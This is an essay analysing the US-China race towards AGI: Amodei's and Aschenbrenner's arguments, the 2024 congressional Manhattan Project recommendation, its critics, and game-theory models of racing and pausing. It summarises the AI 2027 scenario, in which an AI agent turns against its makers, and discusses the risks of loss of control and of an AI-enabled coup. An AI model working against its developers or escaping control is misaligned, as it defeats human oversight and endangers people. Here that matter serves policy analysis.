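Amodei filled part of that gap on 26 January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists what a national security adviser should fear if such a country suddenly appeared. The dangers include AI systems that pursue their own goals, terrorists with biological weapons, and governments that use AI to seize power.

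He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he ranks democratic governments second and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and propaganda outright.

He is blunter about China than he was in 2024. In this essay he compares selling chips to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also compared chip sales to arming North Korea at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He is less certain than Aschenbrenner that AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent, and says only that the stakes are too high to rely on one.

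Amodei also gives the lead a new purpose, now saying that withholding chips would give democracies a buffer of a few years, some of which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner proposed the same use of a lead, but Amodei adds the condition that democracies must still move fast enough to win comfortably. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements. It is consistent on keeping China behind, but Amodei's 2024 entente proposal did not set aside time for caution.

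Amodei calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue developing it and nobody could make them stop. He makes a partial exception for biological weapons, because dictators also fear bioterrorism.

One reader pointed out that Amodei criticises pessimists for treating a neat theory about AI's goals as proof, but is similarly confident about what governments will never agree to. The reader also used growth rates from Epoch AI to estimate how much a freeze on computing power might slow progress. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year, and larger training runs by another four to five. If training runs stopped growing, five years of progress would take almost 12. Another reader doubted that a slowdown would last more than five or ten years, because developers could disguise AI systems by spreading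 them over many sites. Even so, seven extra years is considerably more than Amodei's buffer.

His argument relies on chips, but if they are scarce enough for the United States to hold China back by withholding them, they may also be scarce enough for inspectors to count. Hawks reply that the United States and its allies can withhold chips without China's permission, but inspections require it.

Later in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for stricter domestic regulation than the laws Anthropic had previously backed, which made companies disclose their safety practices. He now wanted independent testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. He compared the system to aircraft certification. He also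 thought that AI might soon resemble nuclear material, in which case governments would need stricter measures.

The proposed coalition remains, with more safety work to do. Its members would coordinate their rules on dangerous models, share chips and defend one another. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he promises that each member will keep full authority over its own affairs. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China could join only by giving up methods its government already uses. Meanwhile, he wants tighter chip controls, arguing that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In September he published another essay, on slowing AI development.

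### Whether anyone wins

Max Tegmark replied to the 2024 version in *The Hopium Wars*. He says Amodei and RAND call the strategy an entente, while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China's government, because "the only winners will be machines" in a race to AGI.

This objection is strong because it does not depend on trusting Beijing. If nobody can control AGI, an American AGI is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and a coalition that speeds up to win brings the disaster sooner. Tegmark also thinks China might hold back if the United States showed it was willing to do the same. One reader asked him what evidence would make him abandon cooperation and support the entente. It is a good question for both sides, since the hawks rarely say what would make them give up on racing.

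Another reader gave the hawks' best answer, which is that people can want to build AGI first without thinking the race suicidal if they believe a lab can build and test it in containment. The test results would then show which treaties and limits the world needs. This answer depends on the containment working. That is awkward for Amodei, who calls misalignment a real risk and says that training an AI is more like growing something than building it. He rejects only the claim that disaster is inevitable or even probable, so he must think the remaining risk is smaller than the risk of letting China lead.

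The same disagreement explains why both sides cite *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, an American company uses a series of AI agents to automate its research, and China steals one of them. According to a comment under *On The Adolescence of Technology* on the forum LessWrong, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but does not work against its makers, and Agent-4 does. When researchers find signs of this, a small committee must decide whether to slow down with China only months behind. In one ending, the committee continues and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and regains control.

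Hawks can point to the theft, and to the committee's lead, without which it could not slow down. Cooperation advocates can point to the first ending, in which the committee carries on because it fears China. Even the happier ending leaves a few people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. None of this is evidence for either side, because the writers chose the plot. The scenario is more useful for showing how little time such a committee might have.

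The LessWrong comment also suggests that Amodei may not see how to persuade China to stop because the evidence that would persuade it does not exist yet. In the story, nobody could have discovered that Agent-3 was misaligned before somebody built it. If that is right, the best moment for an agreement may come very late, when the leader is also closest to winning.

### Whether the essays help to create the race

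Other critics worry about how the essays affect their readers. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an article for Palladium magazine, Werner (2024) points out that China's leaders can read them too. If those leaders believe that the loser of an AI race faces permanent subjugation, they could try to catch up, or they could try to halt everyone's progress by attacking Taiwan and cutting off the supply of advanced chips. She describes a loop in which American restrictions push China to do more, and China's efforts then justify further restrictions. By August 2024, when she wrote, China had restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry.

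Like the hawks, Werner thought AI was too powerful to let a rival gain the advantage, wanted to protect the weights of American models, and did not want China to reach parity. She said loud warnings about China would make sense if China were fully committed to the race while the United States ignored it, but she did not think that was the situation, since China appeared to be about a year behind.

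Werner's remedy is also closer to the entente than it looks. She would give other countries access to frontier models on secure hardware and help them build their own skills and computing power. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also want to share AI's benefits, but they would make sharing conditional on the rival's restraint, while Werner would start early to calm a rival that fears being left behind.

*Situational Awareness* drew a related criticism on the EA Forum in July 2024. Aschenbrenner had insisted that his main claim was a forecast that the government would take over AGI development, whether or not anyone liked it. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such a forecast helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that humanity failed to deal with several threats to its existence in the 20th century because governments treated them as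 matters of national defence rather than of protecting everybody.

Aschenbrenner's answer to both critics is that he expects AI companies worth $10 trillion and visibly automated programming to alert China's leaders even without the essays. Keeping quiet would then gain little and leave Washington unprepared. Events so far don't settle the dispute. Beijing has not attacked Taiwan or, as far as Rendall and colleagues could tell, joined the race. Either China's leaders have not taken the essays seriously or they do not believe them.

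Amodei's January essay drew the objection that he ignores the security dilemma. One critic complained that he treats "autocratic" as if it meant "aggressive". The critic argued that how a government treats its own people is an internal matter, and noted that Amodei himself says the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. In the critic's view, Americans should worry about whether China threatens other countries.

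The hawks have two replies. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Party's intentions, but points to its stated aim of taking Taiwan. Amodei worries that AI that builds better AI could give the leading country an irreversible advantage, and a country in that position might change its mind about conquest. These reasons to fear a Chinese lead give China equal reason to fear an American one, which is the security dilemma.

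Amodei's own plan makes the problem worse. Besides chip controls, which by themselves could pass for a defensive measure, he wants democracies to have military superiority and to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official would be right to read this as a threat.

### How much Washington listened

The charge that the essays drive the race assumes that somebody powerful acted on them, and the clearest evidence of this concerns Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream when he published his "influential manifesto". Five months later, the commission that advises Congress on China recommended something similar. The timing is suggestive but does not show that the commissioners got the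 idea from him. An anonymous post, *Antidote to situational awareness*, goes further and says he deeply influenced the national security establishment, but its only evidence is that Ivanka Trump shared the essay. It adds that *AI 2027* reached a similar audience and argued for the opposite course, with less success.

Amodei clearly has access to people who make policy. His January essay thanks Ben Buchanan and his later one thanks Jason Matheny, both of whom worked in Biden's White House. These connections make it hard to say who influenced whom, especially since Amodei took the name "entente" from RAND, where Matheny had gone, and the chip controls were already two years old when Amodei wrote about the entente.

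Amodei's access did not get him the policies he wanted. In January 2026, a month after Trump agreed to sell H200s to China, he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected chip controls and judicious regulation. In his later essay he was more hopeful, and welcomed an executive order from Trump as a small step towards government oversight of AI. He credited the change in mood to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments.

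## The 2024 call for a US Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, has no power to start one. Congress set it up in 2000 to advise it on what trade with China means for national security. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, describes the commission's stance as generally hardline. The commission's 12 members come from both parties, and all voted for the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which they submitted on 19 November.

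The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) puts AGI first among its 32 recommendations. It says Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for industrial orders, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first. The commissioners did not specify a budget, an agency to run the project or any safety conditions.

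Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He wanted something closer to ordinary procurement than the name suggests, noting that the government had built the atomic bomb and reached the moon through contracts with industry. He later estimated that the project would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years (The Washington Times, 2025). By comparison, the original Manhattan Project cost about $24 billion in today's money, and Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year.

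According to The Washington Times (2024), Kuiken's reason was that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. When Axios asked him about loss of control, he replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day, and that there would be risks to confront along the way. His reply shows who he thinks should own AGI, but he did not say whether any owner could control it, which is what people who fear loss of control want to know.

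### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went further, telling Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's nearly 800-page report for support for this claim. He reported the same day, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that it mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommended racing to build it. OpenAI had made a similar claim in 2017, when it pitched US officials on a supposed Chinese AGI project.

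The chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes state-led Chinese investment in chips of perhaps $197.5 billion since 2014, a national network of data centres in the western provinces, and about 50 companies developing AI models. It also cites a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, which found that 119 involved AI, more than half of them for autonomous vehicles or for surveillance and reconnaissance. This evidence is consistent with China wanting a leading AI industry and a modern army, but it doesn't show that the government is trying to build AGI. The chapter also puts the United States ahead in chips, computing power and models. Industry insiders thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said they were two years behind.

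Lovely also discussed China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in current dollars, when market forecasters already expected $155 billion. He saw this as ordinary industrial ambition. One reader objected that a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what China's leaders privately wanted in 2024, because any decision to race would probably be recent. Lovely replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence that China wasn't racing.

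The reader is right about the plan, and Lovely's answer is slightly too strong. The commissioners received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account makes secret proof unlikely. He told his colleagues not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning and to assume that China could surprise them at any time, which can justify a race whatever China is doing.

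Later testimony also counts against Helberg. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology and were not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The commission's own researchers had turned to competition over the use of AI a month earlier. *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is about how open models and factory data strengthen Chinese industry. The researchers warn that even successful controls on computing power for training might not prevent this.

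Lovely also found technical errors in the chapter, which refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls the company OpenAI "a closed model". The reader who objected to his use of the 2017 plan thought this was nitpicking, and the commissioners could indeed get a product's name wrong and still be right that AGI matters. Their muddled definition of AGI is more serious. They defined it as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two different goals, so Congress would not know when a project it funded had succeeded.

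### What winning would be for

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Lovely on LessWrong with the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had been meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had found no interest in an AI arms race. His contacts were quietly confident that China could let the Americans pay for the breakthroughs, catch up a few years later and sell the results more cheaply. Nobody wanted to champion a billion-dollar training run without explicit backing from China's top leaders. This is second-hand evidence from one observer, and it describes China shortly before DeepSeek released R1.

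Gwern's main question, which does not depend on Hsu being right, is what the United States would do with its lead if it got AGI a year before China. In this scenario, Xi Jinping sees that AGI is possible and orders a crash programme. Washington could hack Chinese labs on a huge scale, bomb them, sell China a licence, or enjoy fast economic growth until China catches up. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects. Asking the AGI for a plan would not help if the government was unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

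Aschenbrenner would at least offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, but the commissioners' recommendation ends with acquiring the technology. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper that appeared soon afterwards, argues that the assumptions behind such a race make it self-defeating.

### Blame on the EA Forum

Some people on the EA Forum thought their community had helped bring about the recommendation. One commenter, who had spent all day crying, wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay and the work behind it began before he took up the subject. Another asked which work that was, and argued that the community's consensus was against a great-power war and that nobody had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on China the way he did. Someone replied that he would probably not have written it without the community's ideas and mentors.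 The second commenter agreed, but thought that by this reasoning all the physicists of the 1930s would share the blame for the atomic bomb.

Participants then argued about export controls. One said the controls were a declaration of hostility that was enough to start an arms race, and that anyone who supported them must therefore find a race acceptable. Another would not go that far, but said that seeing people celebrate export controls as a success for effective altruism had been a reason to expect the movement's later policy work to do harm.

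This second charge is better supported, because people with links to the movement are known to have worked on chip policy, whereas their influence on the commission is a guess. But it conflates two policies. The commissioners wanted the United States to speed up its own AI programme, while a government can withhold chips to slow a rival without speeding up itself.

### Different projects with one name

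A month before the commission's report, Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed that some people wanted a "Manhattan Project" to advance AI and others wanted one to constrain it.

Samuel Hammond, an economist, had proposed a Manhattan Project for safety in May 2023, first in Politico and then at greater length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his proposal, the government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment, which he hoped would "forestall the present arms-race dynamic" among them. Low-risk work could go ahead freely. Companies building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the strongest available, would have to accept outside audits and keep the trained parameters secret. They could do the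 most dangerous work only in government data centres disconnected from outside networks.

Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could afford, including ones it had reason to think dangerous, so that researchers could study how they fail years before such models reached the market. He did not want to slow down, and he admitted that his plan might produce a superintelligence by accident. He reasoned that if alignment turned out to be as hard as the pessimists say, either everyone would die anyway or the project would provide solid grounds for shutting down AI development. His project would need much the same hardware as the commission's, but officials would respond differently to a frightening result.

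Others had similar ideas. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for a "San Francisco Project" to solve alignment before anyone builds AGI. *A+AI* (2024) suggested that a crash programme might need tens of thousands of researchers and should be under international control. It quoted an objection that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand ideas of what AI safety means.

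*Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), by the philosophers Friederich and Dung, develops that kind of objection. They argue that people who talk of "solving" alignment often make five assumptions, each of which may be false: that alignment is all or nothing, that it is a single natural kind, that it is mainly a technical problem, that a solution is realistically achievable, and that success can be clearly measured. The atomic bomb met most of these conditions, since it would either explode or fail to when tested in New Mexico in July 1945. An AI system might be only partly aligned, or aligned by one group's standards but not another's, and no single test would show whether it was aligned.

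Friederich and Dung conclude that the Manhattan Project framing may push society to develop AI faster than is responsible. The worry also applies to Hammond's plan, because officials who expect success to come at a single moment may declare it too soon.

### Security and fewer racers

Aschenbrenner instead used the comparison to mean government control of frontier development. In *Situational Awareness* he predicted that the leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a government-led effort, because a start-up could not protect AGI secrets from foreign spies. A merger would also end the rivalry among American labs that he feared would make them rush.

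Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, supported the commission more directly in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. He agreed that the country needed a Manhattan Project, provided that it prioritized alignment research and pursued several ambitious approaches at once, a condition the commission had not included in its call for a race to AGI.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says good security might involve purpose-built data centres with armed guards, thick concrete walls, computers cut off from outside networks, and staff who each know only part of the work. The original Manhattan Project also had guards and divided up its secrets, but Soviet spies still got the bomb design. Secure buildings would not be enough either, because *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that components from existing supply chains could carry Chinese sabotage into the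 data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, so the project could not be both secure and fast enough for the commissioners, who wanted to win a race.

Merging the American labs might also make the race with China worse, because Beijing would have good reason to treat a secret state programme as a weapon. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reported that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in March 2025 that the Manhattan Project approach could backfire. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, still wanted a huge national AGI effort but preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it drew on the whole of society. A programme as open as Apollo might alarm China less, but it would lose much of the secrecy that attracted Aschenbrenner to a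 central project.

### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the programme. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report while Congress was busy with the budget, according to Axios. That May, Kuiken dismissed the fear of setting off an arms race by saying one was already under way. The commission's next list, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), opens with a proposal for a new agency to consolidate enforcement of export controls and sanctions.

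The US government sometimes follows the commission's recommendations. The commission's second priority for 2024 was ending the duty-free treatment of small parcels, which the Trump administration did in 2025. The AGI project had less to offer, since companies were already spending enormous sums on AI without it.

The "Manhattan Project" slogan outlasted the 2024 proposal. The Energy Department, several of whose laboratories grew out of the original project, called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project" in AI, prompting Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models that speed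 up research.

Genesis resembles the commission's proposal in its wartime language and reliance on private companies. But its stated aim is scientific discovery, and the order did not set AGI as a goal, take over the leading labs' work or provide new money, which only Congress can grant. It also differs from the project Hammond wanted because it does not make companies bring their most dangerous research under government supervision. Genesis may still bring AGI closer, because AI that speeds up science could also speed up AI research.

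By the summer of 2026, a bipartisan bill in Congress had raised a quite different possibility, that the government might step in to shut down dangerous AI systems, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

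## Whether a race defeats the country that starts it

The commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project assumed that a country gains by reaching AGI first. Several researchers have examined that assumption with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They mostly ask whether racing makes sense for a country that cares only about its own security.

### Cutting corners to win

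Later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford report published in a journal in 2016. Each team in the model is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

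A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how bad the team thinks losing is compared with a disaster, so a country that thinks extinction is far worse than defeat has low enmity, however much it dislikes its rival.

A team that drops some precautions is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where μ is the maximum capability, e the enmity and n the number of teams. If μ is larger than en, the risk is zero. More teams or more enmity raise the risk, while a higher μ lowers it because skill then matters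 more than skipping precautions.

They have similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
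| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. However, when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams drop precautions and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

The United States and China follow each other's progress closely and are deeply suspicious of each other, so they are nearer the right-hand column than the left. The percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out the possibility that a country attacks its rival or agrees with it to stop.

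### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the hawks' premises and use them to argue against racing. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A country has little reason to race unless both are true, but in that case, they argue, it must overcome the risks of war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy before it can benefit from winning.

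A nuclear-armed rival that accepted the premises might attack an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States need not race either. The United States might hide the project, but the construction and electricity use would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, in which case the race is too close to leave time for safety. The United States also gains no lead if China can steal the results, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

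This argument is weaker if the rival does not yet take superintelligence seriously. A country that expects its rival to do so only later, as Aschenbrenner did, has a reason to build its lead in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, are less sure that a rival would attack. They note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. They think a government would be more likely to attack if it could see another country's AI improving itself, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

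Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall probability of losing control of an AI, but they argue that if the military premise is true, losing control would be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces would also threaten the United States if it escaped control. A decisive advantage also probably requires a sudden leap in capability, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. A sudden leap would leave researchers very little time to adapt methods designed for weaker systems. The argument about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood depends on how much time alignment needs, which nobody knows.

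The danger to democracy comes from the same military advantage. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have that advantage over other Americans too, and could stage a coup much more easily. Soldiers can decide to refuse illegal orders, but an AI would refuse them only if its developers had built it to. This danger should trouble hawks who want to race to protect democracy. It is less likely to deter a selfish government, since a state can survive the loss of its democracy and its leader may even welcome that loss.

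### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers they describe turn the race into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and the problem is to give each side enough confidence that the other will hold back.

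In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps these last two figures, which would contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That fits their claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold is low because they assume that restraint by both is worth five times as much to a country as racing alone.

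They also describe a case in which a rational government builds superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if Washington doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

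*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when each game applies. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them gets AGI. The winner receives A and the loser B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with a probability x of less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, war and loss of control.

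A country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating against a slower rival. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than the shared cost, c, and a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma, if it is less. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so the countries have a chance of restraint only if c is more than 2.

Despite its title, the report does not say which game the two countries are playing. Its model also assumes, pessimistically, that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, holding back prevents no harm, so racing is always the best reply. The RAND researchers acknowledge that a second racer might add to the risk. If so, holding back alone could still be worthwhile.

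They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint lasts longer if slower development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, restraint can become harder if the gain from racing exceeds the shared harm, and easier if the harm is larger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a bleaker game in which the two countries sabotage each other. Root finds that cooperation may become possible once he adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

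In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise it. At first, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Next, they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not bring dominance. An AI at "capability level" 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one just behind it.

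A country now gets the same payoff from racing as from holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so a cautious government looking only at these payoffs would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the risk of catastrophe only when both countries race, although a lone racer can lose control of its AI too. Including that risk would bring the lone racer's payoff below 3 and produce a trust dilemma. They add that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, and they decline to say what it should do if the rival is certain to race.

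### A worked example

Suppose that for each country a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win v, a catastrophe 0 and a joint pause 0.8. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 30% and each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5v). If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability q. Its expected payoff is 1 − q, and the paused country's is (1 − q)v.

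| Assumptions | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.2, q = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| v = 0.2, q = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.15 | Trust dilemma |
| v = 0.9, q = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.665 | 0.675 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

The numbers are illustrative. A joint pause becomes stable when q passes 0.2, because racing alone is then worth less than 0.8. The value of v does not affect this threshold. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a philosophy teacher uses a similar model to make the same point, that fear of losing cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

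Fear of losing does affect how much trust a country needs. In the middle row, it should pause only if it is at least 84% sure that its rival will pause too. If v were 0.5, it would need to be 75% sure. Both thresholds are much higher than the one in nine implied by Katzke and Futerman's numbers, so we learn little about how hard an agreement would be by calling the race a trust dilemma. In the bottom row a country needs no trust, but that requires v to be above 0.875, meaning that losing is nearly as good as winning.

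The two sides disagree about q and v, and nobody can measure either. Hawks tend to put q low for a careful American project, and v very low because they fear permanent domination by a dictatorship. Cooperation advocates put q higher. People who doubt that the winner could dominate a nuclear power have reason to put v higher. The value of the pause is also open to dispute. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might put it at 0.7, and a pause would then be stable only if q exceeded 0.3.

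### The hawks' best answers

Both countries in the example hold the same beliefs. Suppose instead that Washington puts q at 0.25 and Beijing puts it at 0.1, with v at 0.2 for both. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington expects this, and since it would get 0.42 by racing and 0.15 by pausing, it races too. One government that doubts the risk is enough to start a race between two countries that would both prefer a joint pause. The sceptic could equally be Washington, and the obvious remedy is to persuade the sceptical government.

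Shared beliefs may not be enough either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a leader and a laggard in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one possible outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning an even contest in which the winner takes everything. In the version of the model with the least technological uncertainty, this leader would pause even against a racing rival once the harm from a catastrophe was about equal to the value of victory. The laggard would keep racing until the harm was 3.7 times as great. Pausing alone would cut the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 67%.

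Roussel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moratorium can serve both countries if they fear a catastrophe enough, and that this fear is growing. Their evidence reveals little about Beijing because it is mostly Western: American opinion polls, statements by researchers, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for banning superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

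Hawks also worry about undetected cheating. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas safety advocates think building a superintelligence is the same as "firing" it. If a rival secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it, nobody could retaliate. Ash thinks a pause makes sense only if the risk of catastrophe is well above 50%. The essay replies that this threshold assumes the harm of a catastrophe would be no greater than the benefit of victory. If the harm would be nine times as great, a 10% risk is enough for a pause to make sense, because the cheater would face that risk too.

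That reply works while the risk stays high, but a pause is meant to lower it. If safety research during the pause reduced q from 0.25 to 0.1, the countries would move from the middle row of the table to the top one, and each would again gain by cheating. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect pausing to be rational only until further safety gains are worth less than getting ahead of the rival. An agreement could reduce the temptation to cheat by promising both countries a share of whatever they eventually built, which would make the pause worth more than 0.8. The agreement would still need inspectors who could catch a cheater in time.

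The hawks' remaining answer is that a lead gives the leader time for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. They can find support in the oldest of these models, by Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level in that model equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so doubling a small lead doubles the leader's safety. But the leader in the model wants only to finish just ahead and uses all the rest of its lead for precautions, whereas Amodei wants democracies to keep moving fast enough to win comfortably.

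Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead would survive. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the most determined state spies. They also argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop, because a test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if competition forces the company to continue. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

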